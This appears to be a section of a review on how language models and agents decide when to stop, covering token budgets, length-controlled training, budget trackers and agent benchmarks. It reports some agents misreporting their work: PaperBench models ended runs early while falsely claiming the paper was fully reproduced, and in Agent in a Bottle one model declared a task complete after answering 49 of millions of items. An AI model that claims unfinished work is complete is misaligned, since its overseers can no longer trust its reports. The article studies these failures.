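Training raises accuracy from 93.9 to 94.4 percent when responses that hit the 16,384-token cap count as wrong, but lowers it from 95.2 to 94.7 percent when the software prompts the model for an answer at the cap. The trained model finishes before the cap more often, which improves the first score, but it is slightly less likely to have the right answer.

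A single accuracy figure can't separate these effects. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, propose a competing-risks model, a method that medical statisticians use when a patient may experience one of several events. At any token budget B, every response is in one of three states:

share right by B + share wrong by B + share unfinished at B = 100%

The paper gives three responses by Qwen3-8B to a question asking for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. In the first, the model reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In the second, it made an arithmetic error when testing 97, rejected that number and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the third, it was still testing primes when it hit the 4,096-token cap. The table shows how these responses would score under two lower budgets.

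| Budget | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished | Right out of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |

Accuracy among finished responses falls by half, although the extra tokens didn't make any correct answer wrong. The unpruned model's accuracy on AIME fell for the same reason when researchers extended its unfinished traces.

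Counting unfinished responses as wrong avoids this problem, but the score then doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unfinished ones. A model that finishes every response and gets 30 percent wrong would score the same as one that makes no mistakes but runs out of tokens 30 percent of the time, even though only the second could benefit from a higher cap.

Jiang and colleagues predict the three shares by estimating, at each token count, how often responses still running finish with a right answer and how often with a wrong one. From these rates they can calculate the shares at any budget up to the cap in the data. They used the predictions to choose a model and a token cap for each new MATH question. With hypothetical prices, this cut the average cost by 53 percent compared with a strong reference, while the share of questions with a right answer fell from 97.3 to 96.4 percent. Like the deadlines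 in *ThoughtTerminator*, the predictions use only the text of the question.

### Training against low-value tokens

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, report larger savings than Brown and colleagues do, and their results show why the distinction matters. They start from the idea that some tokens in a trace contribute much less than others, and use the model's own probabilities to find them. For each token,

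normalized score = (log probability of the token − average for the response) / standard deviation for the response

A negative score means the model was less certain of the token than usual. In one trace, an early "Wait" with a score of +0.47 led the model to discover that it had misread the question. A late "Wait" with a score of −4.13 led it to reopen a step it had already confirmed, which wasted about 700 tokens.

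The method treats the stretches of text with the highest scores as the core of the response. Reinforcement learning penalizes the tokens outside the core when a response exceeds a length limit, which becomes stricter as training proceeds. The table shows the results for the version that shortened Qwen3-4B's responses most.

| Benchmark | Original: accuracy, tokens | Trained: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
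| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 7,683 | 33.3%, 2,253 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0%, 4,195 | 88.2%, 1,246 |
| AMC | 72.3%, 6,274 | 66.3%, 2,092 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.4%, 6,376 | 56.1%, 1,952 |
| Average | 62.4%, 6,132 | 61.0%, 1,886 |

The average loss is only 1.4 points with 69 percent fewer tokens, but the loss on AMC, another set of competition problems, is 6 points. The gain on AIME is a single problem out of 30.

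The baseline is also weaker than it looks, because all these responses were capped at 8,192 tokens. The original model averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME, so many of its responses must have reached the cap. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 77.1 percent with an average of 8,728 tokens. If that figure covers the same benchmarks, the cap lowered the original model's score by about 15 points. The trained model's responses are much shorter and would gain little from a higher cap, so the amount by which it trails an uncapped original could be closer to 16 points than to 1.4.

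Truncation distorts the paper's comparison with larger models even more. Zeng and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, after their training, scores 62.7 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 54.4 percent at a similar average length. But two other large models, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems, apparently because a cap of that size cut off every response. Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens on AIME and solved 10 percent, so it was probably subject to the same cap, while the trained model could use up to 8,192 tokens. The result shows how badly a low cap can hurt a strong model, but it is weak evidence of which model reasons better.

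The researchers also tried training a model to imitate traces with the low-scoring parts removed. This failed, and they suspect that useful corrections often score low too. Without those corrections, the remaining steps no longer follow from one another. Too much pressure to be brief during reinforcement learning can also make the model repeat itself, so its responses grow longer as its accuracy collapses.

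### Obeying a stated length

The methods above leave the length of a response to the model. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to obey a length that the user chooses. They added "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − tokens written|

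If the target is 1,000 tokens, a right answer in 2,000 tokens scores 0.7, and a wrong answer in exactly 1,000 scores 0. A right answer would have to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to score below a wrong answer that hits it.

On mathematics benchmarks, the model's average response length came within about 3 percent of the target, but in that average, responses that are too long offset ones that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this problem, was 18 percent, and further training reduced it to 10 percent. The average length missed the target by 21 percent on other reasoning tasks and by 41 percent on general knowledge, which is still much closer than models without this training usually get when given a length in the prompt.

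Aggarwal and Welleck also compared L1 directly with cutting a model off. They applied the budget forcing of *s1* to the model L1 was trained from, and at 512 and 1,024 tokens L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate. Words that indicate checking and self-correction were about half as frequent in L1's 512-token responses as in its 4,096-token responses, so the short traces aren't just the beginnings of long ones, and the model had room to reach an answer. Some of the advantage may come from training on short responses. A copy of the starting model trained under the same 4,096-token limit, but without any stated target, was about one point more accurate than L1.

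Meeting a token target is a different skill from choosing the right one. The training targets were random, so they were unrelated to how much work each problem needed. The reward even encourages padding. If a problem takes 300 tokens and the target is 3,000, a right answer that uses 300 tokens gets a reward of 0.19, while one that uses all 3,000 gets 1.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum:

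reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × (0.5 + α × (n − tokens written)), with the second factor kept between 0 and 1

Suppose α is again 0.0003. A right answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and one that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8. If the model has a 50 percent chance of being right with 1,000 tokens left, its expected reward for stopping there is 0.4. Using all the remaining tokens gives a higher expected reward only if it raises that chance above 80 percent.

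This is closer to calibrated stopping, because using more tokens can now lower the reward. L1-Max often did better than the exact version with as little as half the tokens. But the penalty still depends on the user's limit. A right answer in 1,000 tokens earns 0.5 if the limit is 1,000 and the full reward if the limit is 2,700. Once a response is about 1,700 tokens below the limit, making it shorter doesn't increase the reward, so a generous limit removes the incentive to stop early on an easy question.

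Naver used both rewards to train one of its models. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the company trained the model for about 300 steps to match an exact length, then for about 100 steps to stay below a maximum, with limits between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

A user who specifies a number of tokens has to know beforehand how difficult the question is. *E1*, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, addresses this by training the model to follow a relative level of effort instead. At the highest level, the model adapts the number of tokens to the difficulty of the problem. The user still decides how much effort is worthwhile, but no longer has to translate that into tokens.

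### Damage to the hardest questions

A benchmark average can hide a drop in accuracy on hard questions after training. Suppose 90 of 100 questions are easy and 10 are hard. If training leaves accuracy on the easy questions unchanged but lowers it on the hard ones from 50 to 40 percent, the overall score drops by only one point. Most of the saved tokens can come from the easy questions, so the result looks like a good tradeoff.

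Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Qwen3-4B with different stopping weights on 128 harder problems.

| Stopping weight | Accuracy on harder problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6% | 94.9% | 4,904 |
| 0.01 | 86.1% | 94.8% | 4,789 |
| 0.025 | 84.6% | 95.1% | 4,410 |
| 0.05 | 84.2% | 95.3% | 3,643 |
| 0.10 | 80.5% | 94.6% | 2,890 |

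The main version, with a weight of 0.10, loses 5 points on the harder problems and almost nothing on MATH-500. The researchers also chose a weight of 0.025, which saved the most tokens while staying within one point of the original on the harder problems. That weight saves only 10 percent of tokens on MATH-500, compared with 41 percent at 0.10. Each row comes from a single trained copy, so small differences between rows may be noise, but the 5-point drop at 0.10 is large.

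Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With a weight of 0.10, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, and by 2.6 points on 40 AMC problems, but rose by 3.8 points on OlympiadBench. On GPQA, the model used only 13 percent fewer tokens and kept its accuracy, which is desirable if the questions needed most of the reasoning.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Mathematics suits the method of Brown and colleagues particularly well, because software can extract a short answer at any point in a trace and check whether it changes later. An agent halfway through fixing a bug or searching for a document often has no such answer. It may have to take several more actions before anyone can tell whether its approach works.

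## Agents that finish with budget left

A half-finished agent run often has no answer to check, so researchers have studied early stopping by changing whether the agent or the harness can end the run. An agent that does better when it can't end the run itself had probably been stopping too early. If results improve when the harness no longer enforces the limit, the limit had been cutting off useful work.

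### Taking away the option to finish

In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI gave agents 12 hours to reproduce, from scratch, the results of each of 20 machine-learning papers. Rubrics written with the papers' authors divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model judges whether a submission meets each one. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

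In the standard setup, an agent could end its run by calling a tool, which the researchers presented as an "end task" tool to discourage models from calling it too soon. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still frequently finished early, claiming either that it had reproduced the whole paper or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Models that chose to stop early usually claimed that the instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

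Starace and colleagues then removed the tool, so the agent had to keep working until the time ran out. They also changed the prompts to ask the model at every turn to take only the next step. The table shows the average scores in percent before and after these changes. The last two columns cover the requirements for writing the right code and for running it successfully.

| Model | Overall score | Writing code | Running code |
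|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 → 8.5 | 5.1 → 16.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| o1 | 13.2 → 24.4 | 19.5 → 43.3 | 5.7 → 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 → 16.1 | 35.4 → 27.5 | 1.8 → 1.1 |

The tool and the prompts changed together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Claude seldom finished early, so losing the tool could hardly have hurt it, and the new prompts are the more likely cause of its drop. The prompts may also explain part of o1's gain. In early trials, o1 tended to attempt the whole task in one response, and a prompt that asks for one step at a time would discourage this even if the agent could still end its run.

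The extra work also went almost entirely into writing code. The o1 agent more than doubled its score for that but didn't get more of the code to run. Giving it 36 hours instead of 12 raised its overall score only to 26.0 percent. On the four papers where researchers tracked progress over time, most of its improvement came in the first hour. Doctoral students and graduates in machine learning started more slowly on the same papers but overtook o1 after about a day, so o1 still had plenty left to do.

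The o1 agent had therefore been stopping too early, but its best stopping point was probably closer to one hour than to twelve. A 12-hour run cost about $400 per paper, and without the option to finish, the agent couldn't avoid spending money on hours that added little.

### Removing the cutoff

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models. Each agent had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens and 10 hours. This is far too little for the model to read every item, so the agent had to build something that could process them using fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. It could check its remaining tokens and time at any point, and it was warned that the harness would end the run when either ran out.

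Ten models attempted three tasks twice each, for 60 runs. The harness stopped 21 of them at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered a complete set of answers. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol reasoned that it should keep "an eye on the budget", then started a script that labeled thousands of items through calls to the model. The budget ran out soon afterwards.

The researchers repeated these 21 runs with the same stated budget but without the cutoff. Some agents improved substantially. The tasks in the table are recognizing text written by language models (RAID), extracting product attributes (MAVE) and judging whether a product matches a search (ESCI). Each score is an average over two runs. The last column compares the new score with the same model's score when it reads a sample of items one at a time.

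| Agent and task | With cutoff | Without cutoff | Share of item-by-item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, RAID | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, RAID | 0.500 | 0.800 | 86% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, MAVE | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, ESCI | 0.198 | 0.272 | 49% |

Much of the gain on RAID probably comes from submitting any answer at all. An empty submission scores 0.5, which is what GPT 5.6 Sol averaged under the cutoff. Opus 5 failed to deliver in one of its six runs, and its averages on the other two tasks are too high to include an empty submission. If the failed run was on RAID and scored 0.5, its other RAID run must have scored about 0.926, almost the same as the average without the cutoff, which would mean the agent needed only enough time to submit.

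The comparison also slightly favors the agents, because the researchers repeated only the runs that had gone badly enough to hit the limit, and some of those would do better on a second attempt by luck. Even so, the number of runs that fell clearly short of the model's item-by-item performance dropped only from 48 to 47.

In the other 39 runs, the agent chose to stop, sometimes with most of its budget left. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete early. In one run, it opened the input file with a tool that displayed the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. It treated those lines as the whole workload, answered 49 items out of millions and finished with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. Sonnet 5 ran an unmodified small model over the MAVE items in both of its attempts, with poor results, and stopped after using 4.68 million tokens in one and 1.00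 million in the other.

Sonthalia and colleagues didn't test what happens when the agents that stopped voluntarily are forced to continue, so it is unclear how many would have improved. Flash-Lite would have needed to detect that its file was incomplete, and a larger budget wouldn't have helped it do that.

### A limit on tool calls

In both experiments the harness imposed the change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a study led by Google researchers and later revised, asked whether an agent would use its resources better if it received regular reminders of what remained. Their agents answer questions with two tools, one that runs a web search and one that opens a page. Each tool has its own limit, and the goal is to

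maximize the share of questions answered correctly, subject to

calls to tool i on question x ≤ limit for tool i, for every tool and every question.

The researchers chose tool calls over tokens because calls determine how much outside information the agent can get, and because it is hard to set a sensible token limit in advance for a task with many steps. They measure what the agent actually spent separately:

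cost = price of all tokens + sum over tools of (calls × price per call)

Each search or page is priced at a tenth of a cent. In the main experiment, a question cost the standard agent 9.9 cents, of which its 15.6 calls made up only 1.6 cents. The limit therefore applies to a small part of the cost, although each call also adds text that the model has to read.

The standard agent works until it answers or reaches a limit, and it isn't told how much budget remains. The table shows its results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

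| Limit per tool | Searches | Pages opened | Questions that hit the search limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 0% | 12.6% |

The agent makes about 14 searches whether it is allowed 30 or 100. This is to be expected because the agent doesn't know its limit, though Liu and colleagues call it a rigid strategy and the main obstacle to better performance. The agent's accuracy is more informative. When allowed 100 searches, it gives up or settles on an answer with more than 80 left, and it is wrong seven times out of eight.

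The pattern also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 23 searches when the limit was 30, and 30 searches when the limit was 100. The lower limit cut it off on 43 percent of questions.

### Telling the agent what remains

The Budget Tracker is a short block of text that the harness inserts after every tool response. When an agent has made 14 of its 100 searches, the block reads "Query Budget Used: 14, Query Budget Remaining: 86", and it also lists the used and remaining budget for pages. In the paper's main description, the block ends with the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources."

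The prompt at the start of the run also contains a spending schedule:

| Budget remaining | Searches per round | Pages per round | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied ones | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise ones | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused one | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | Answer, or answer "None" |

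In the most prominent result, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool answered 12.8 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, slightly more than the standard agent with a limit of 100. It also made 40 percent fewer searches and cost 31 percent less.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
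| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Most of this saving comes from the lower limit. When both agents have 10 calls per tool, the one with the tracker runs more searches, opens almost twice as many pages and costs 31 percent more. Each right answer costs about the same, 53 cents against 50 for the standard agent. The tracker is still useful, since the agent using it with a limit of 10 is more accurate and costs less than the standard agent with a limit of 30. It works by making the agent do more within the lower limit.

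When both agents were allowed 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and HLE-Search contains 200 very difficult questions that require a search. The figures below are percentages averaged over three runs, with the reported spread.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
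| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 ± 1.2 → 14.6 ± 1.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 → 32.9 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 21.8 ± 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 ± 0.5 → 10.7 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.7 → 28.7 ± 1.7 | 14.7 ± 1.1 → 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 ± 0.6 → 14.0 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 1.7 → 31.1 ± 1.2 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 23.0 ± 0.5 |

The tracker's gains range from 1.0 to 2.6 points. In six of the nine comparisons the ranges overlap, so each of those six is weak evidence on its own. The nine together are more convincing because they all favor the tracker. If it made no difference, nine independent comparisons would all favor it only 1 time in 512. These nine share questions and models, so the true odds are less extreme. The tracker probably has a real effect of about two points.

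The researchers also tried a version of budget forcing. When an agent was about to answer, they told it to "Wait" and keep searching. The standard agent improved and then leveled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving.

### Whether the counts make the difference

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to budget awareness, meaning that the agent adapts its strategy to its remaining budget. As evidence, they note that the agent with the tracker opens more pages per search and so reads its results more deeply. They also describe runs in which it searched broadly with a large budget and precisely with a small one.

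However, the prompt includes instructions for this behavior, with the number of searches and pages to use at each stage. An agent that has made 14 of its 100 allowed searches has 86 percent left, which puts it in the schedule's top category, where the advice is to explore broadly. That advice alone could lead it to continue. Testing the researchers' explanation would require giving an agent the same encouragement and schedule but no counts, or false ones. They don't report such a test, so the gains could come from the counts, the instructions or both.

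Their results on software tasks are better evidence that the counts matter. The agent was Gemini 3 Flash, which worked on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single limit on all its commands.

| Agent | Limit | Issues resolved | Commands used | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5¢ |
| Standard | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4¢ |
| Standard | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6¢ |
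| With tracker | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9¢ |
| With tracker | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3¢ |

At a limit of 50, the tracker adds 18.6 points without the agent using more commands. The standard agent averaged 46 commands and improved by 16 points when allowed ten more, so the lower limit must have cut off many of its runs, presumably before it had submitted a fix. An agent that sees the limit approaching can submit what it has. At a limit of 70, which cuts off fewer runs, the tracker's advantage shrinks to 7 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from meeting a deadline, which some of the agents in *Agent in a Bottle* failed to do.

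A test on customer-service conversations gave similar results. With a limit of 10 calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 55.5 percent of attempts with the tracker and 47.8 percent without it, and it used fewer calls with the tracker (5.4 against 6.3). The standard agent's results were identical at limits of 30 and 50, which suggests that neither limit affected it. The tracker raised the success rate by 2.4 and 4.2 percentage points at those limits, but with 114 tasks and four attempts at each, gains of that size could be due to chance.

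### BATS, step by step

The second method in the paper, Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS), builds the counts into a longer procedure. Suppose a question asks for a scientist who was born in the 1890s, worked in two named countries and once misspelled a colleague's name in a book. BATS proceeds as follows:

1. The agent divides the clues into broad ones, which can produce candidates, and narrow ones, which can confirm them. Here it would start with the birth date and the countries and leave the misspelling for later.
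2. It writes a plan as a branching checklist. Each step has a status, such as pending, done or failed, and a record of the calls it used. The agent never deletes a step, so it can see what it has already tried.
3. It searches and reads, receives the updated counts after each call and revises the plan.
4. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model compare the answer with every clue and label each clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
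5. The model then chooses between three decisions. It declares success if the answer satisfies every clue. It continues if a few clues remain open, the approach looks sound and the budget allows more work. Otherwise it pivots, which means dropping the approach and starting another.
6. After a success or a pivot, a summary replaces the full record of the attempt, and the agent starts again with the remaining budget.
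7. The run ends when the agent has used up its searches or its pages. A language model then picks the best of the verified answers, or the harness returns the last candidate if there are none.

The table compares BATS with the standard agent, with 100 calls per tool for both. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
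| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 24.6 | 31.5 → 46.0 | 20.5 → 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 14.3 | 26.5 → 34.3 | 14.7 → 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 19.1 | 29.1 → 41.5 | 20.5 → 29.0 |

These gains are well beyond the variation between runs, but BATS does much more work than the standard agent. On BrowseComp, BATS with Gemini 2.5 Pro made 87 searches and opened 14 pages per question, which cost about $1.10. The standard agent stopped after 14 searches and cost $0.10.

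A fairer comparison gives the standard agent as many calls as BATS by having it attempt each question several times and taking the most common answer. BATS was still more accurate on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, both at equal numbers of calls and at equal cost, though the paper shows the margins only in charts. This suggests that BATS uses its calls better than simple repetition, possibly because each new attempt starts with a summary of what went wrong before.

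To see which parts matter, the researchers removed planning and verification from a version that stops at the first verified answer. All figures are percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATS, runs until a budget is used up | 24.6 | 46.0 | 27.0 |
| Stops at the first verified answer | 18.7 | 39.1 | 23.0 |
| The same, without planning | 17.0 | 34.6 | 20.0 |
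| The same, without verification | 15.4 | 37.7 | 22.0 |
| The same, without either | 14.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |

Verification contributes more than planning on BrowseComp, but less on the other two sets. Continuing after the first verified answer contributes more than either one on all three sets. HLE-Search has only 200 questions, so its differences of one or two points may be noise.

### Using a budget and knowing when to stop

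The only signal in BATS that the work is finished is the model's verification of an answer. Starting again after that signal raises accuracy by 4 to 7 points, as the first two rows of that table show. This gain is possible only if the first verified answer was often wrong and a later attempt was right. The check is therefore too lenient to use as a stopping signal, at least on questions this hard.

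The full version doesn't need such a signal, because the problem as Liu and colleagues define it gives the agent no reason to stop. It limits the number of calls but assigns no value to unused ones, so the right policy is to keep going until the budget runs out. Calibrated stopping would also have to account for the resources each call uses.

By the paper's figures, BATS costs about $1.00 more per question on BrowseComp than the standard agent, and its accuracy is 12 percentage points higher. Each additional correct answer therefore costs about $8. A user should prefer BATS if a correct answer is worth more than that to them, and otherwise the standard agent, which stops after 14 searches. Neither agent takes the value of an answer into account.

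The version that stops at the first verified answer comes closer to making a stopping decision. The researchers tested it on BrowseComp-ZH with limits from 3 to 200 calls per tool. Its accuracy rose from 29.8 to 37.4 percent across that range, while the standard agent's never exceeded 30.7. It reached over 37 percent for about 23 cents a question, less than half the cost of getting a similar result from repeated standard runs. In the ablation, what appears to be the same version scored 39.1 percent at a limit of 100, so differences of a point or two mean little.

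As the limit grew, this version also made more calls before it accepted an answer. Liu and colleagues see this as strategic use of the budget, but it could equally mean that the agent treats the limit as a sign of how long to work. A low limit can force an agent to stop before it otherwise would, so some increase in calls is reasonable as the limit rises. But once the limit is well above what a question needs, raising it further doesn't change the resources the next search uses or what it is likely to find, so it shouldn't change when the agent stops.

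On hard questions, where more searching usually helps, both kinds of agent would score higher with a larger limit. To tell them apart, we need questions on which further searching can't help, so we can test whether the agent still answers later when the limit is larger.

### Feedback on spending and hard limits

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and overspend. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave tools different prices and tested whether agents would stay within a fixed budget. It used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online services for data such as company accounts. Each task had a budget of 50 credits and about 20 tools priced at random between 5 and 50 credits, so two calls at the average price would exceed the budget.

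In the version with feedback, the agent sees every price in advance and its total spending after each call, but nothing prevents it from overspending. A task counts as solved only if the answer is good and the total stays within the budget.

| Model and method | Stayed within budget | Solved | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 102.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, cost feedback | 67.2% | 30.9% | 43.4 |
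| GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, no cost information | 24.7% | 18.1% | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, cost feedback | 87.6% | 48.5% | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 nano, INTENT | 100% | 76.0% | 29.2 |

Feedback greatly reduced overspending, but GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded the budget in 32.8 percent of tasks and GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, in 12.4 percent. In one example, a user asked for Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent spent 38 credits on the cash flow and noted that 12 remained. It then said it would use those 12 credits for the balance sheet, without comparing them with the balance sheet's cost of 23 credits, which was also in its input.

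A harness can easily keep an agent from exceeding its budget by refusing any call that costs more than the agent has left. But the agent may still spend its credits on affordable calls and then lack the money to finish. INTENT, a planner from Liu, Tian and colleagues, tries to predict this before each call.

When the agent proposes a call, INTENT simulates the rest of the run. A small language model writes plausible tool responses, always assuming that the tool delivers what the agent wanted, and the agent continues from these invented responses until it would give its answer. This produces a list of the calls that the agent is planning. A second small model then estimates the probability p that each call will really deliver. If the agent repeats a call until it works, and every try has the same chance, it needs 1/p tries on average, so

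estimated cost of the plan = γ × sum over planned calls of (price / p)

The factor γ sets how cautious the planner is, and the researchers use 0.5. INTENT allows the call if the agent can afford it and the estimate fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the planned calls with their prices and probabilities so the agent can choose a different plan.

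In the Google example, the agent with INTENT first proposed the same 38-credit call. The planner estimated a 35 percent chance that it would work, which made the expected cost about 109 credits. A later call for the income statement added 11 credits. Half of the total was 60 credits, which was over the budget, so INTENT blocked the 38-credit call. The agent next proposed a 7-credit tool with a 2 percent chance of working, and INTENT blocked that too. The agent then found a 9-credit tool that passed the check, bought the income statement and the balance sheet, and finished with 7 credits left.

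The paper presents this run as a success, but the final answer contains an error. The agent estimated Google's short-term debts by subtracting shareholders' equity from total liabilities, which isn't a valid method, so the ratio it reported is meaningless. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers in the study, and some of those it accepted may have similar errors. This affects every method compared, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for the ranking.

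Most of the advantage over plain feedback comes from blocking calls that are likely to waste money and telling the agent why, rather than from the simulation. When the researchers switched the simulation off and checked only the next call, adjusted for its chance of failure, GPT-4.1 mini solved 60.2 percent of tasks instead of 63.8. When they replaced the second model's estimates with each tool's average success rate, it solved 62.7 percent.

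The study also tests an independent implementation of BATS, adapted to use a single budget for all tools. With GPT-4.1 mini, it solved 53.0 percent of tasks, well above feedback alone. With GPT-5 nano, it solved 52.8 percent, fewer than either of two simpler methods that also enforced the budget, and used more than twice as many tokens as INTENT. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as feedback alone. The study's budget covers only the price of tools, so the extra tokens don't count against either method.

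Agents with INTENT spent only about half their credits and solved far more tasks than agents that spent most of theirs, so unspent budget isn't in itself a sign of giving up. But INTENT doesn't determine whether an agent has done enough. It assumes the agent has all the information it needs whenever it decides to answer, and it checks whether the remaining plan fits the budget, not whether the result would justify the spending.

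## When a search tool stops working

Once an agent's search tool has stopped working, more searches can't help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used failing tools to test whether evidence or the deadline makes agents stop. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 described every search result as irrelevant. At its sixth step it recalled that Barlow, a person in the question, was in a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions. When the harness made it answer the same question after five useless results, it answered correctly.

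Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that language models with search tools often search when it doesn't improve the answer, and that poor search results make this worse. An agent might keep searching because it misjudges the results it has, because it overestimates the chance that the next search will succeed, or because it judges both correctly but doesn't act on those judgments. Zhang and colleagues measured these three possibilities separately.

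### A tool that fails on schedule

The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer takes two steps, such as finding which band a singer belongs to and then where that band formed. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent could search for an article, look up a keyword in the current article or finish with an answer. The harness ended each run after eight actions, counting the final answer as one. The basic prompt left out both this limit and the fact that a missing answer counted as wrong.

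To make the tool fail, the harness replaced its result with a paragraph from a different question. There were six patterns:

- The tool always works.
- It never works.
- It fails once and then recovers.
- It fails twice and then recovers.
- It fails three times and then recovers.
- It works twice and then fails for the rest of the run.

An agent that stops using the search tool after the first useless result does badly when the tool later recovers, while an agent that keeps using it wastes actions when the tool never recovers. Overall success is the average over all six patterns on 300 questions.

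After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The original conversation continued without the question, so the question couldn't affect the agent's behavior. In another copy, they asked three of the models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. They compared these judgments and estimates with what the agent did next.

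### Comparing decisions at the same step

An agent that acts on its judgments should become more likely to answer as useless results accumulate. Zhang and colleagues first planned to compare how often agents answered after one or two failed results and after four or five. But when a tool fails from the start, the number of failures grows with time, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had found, scored +50 percentage points on this measure.

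They therefore compared decisions at the same step:

time-matched contrast = share answering after only useless results − share answering when an earlier result was useful

In both cases, the agent has just judged the latest result useless. The researchers average the difference over decisions made after three to six results, giving more weight to steps where both kinds of history are common. They leave out the final action because any agent has a reason to answer then.

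The table shows how the contrast would come out for four invented agents after five results.

| How the agent decides | Answers after five useless results | Answers if the second result was useful | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts useless results in a row | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows a clock | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Waits for the last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers once it has found something | 10% | 40% | −30 points |

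A positive contrast means a longer run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop. We would expect a contrast of zero from an agent that stops by the clock or at the deadline. A negative contrast means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful, which may be reasonable. For example, if it found the singer's band before the tool failed, it might remember where the band formed.

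To separate the two influences, the researchers also fitted a model to every decision that followed a useless result:

chance of answering = baseline for the step and failure pattern + β × (useless results in a row) + γ × (1 if an earlier result was useful, otherwise 0)

Here β measures the effect of each further useless result, and γ measures the effect of having found something earlier.

### Agents recognize useless results and keep searching

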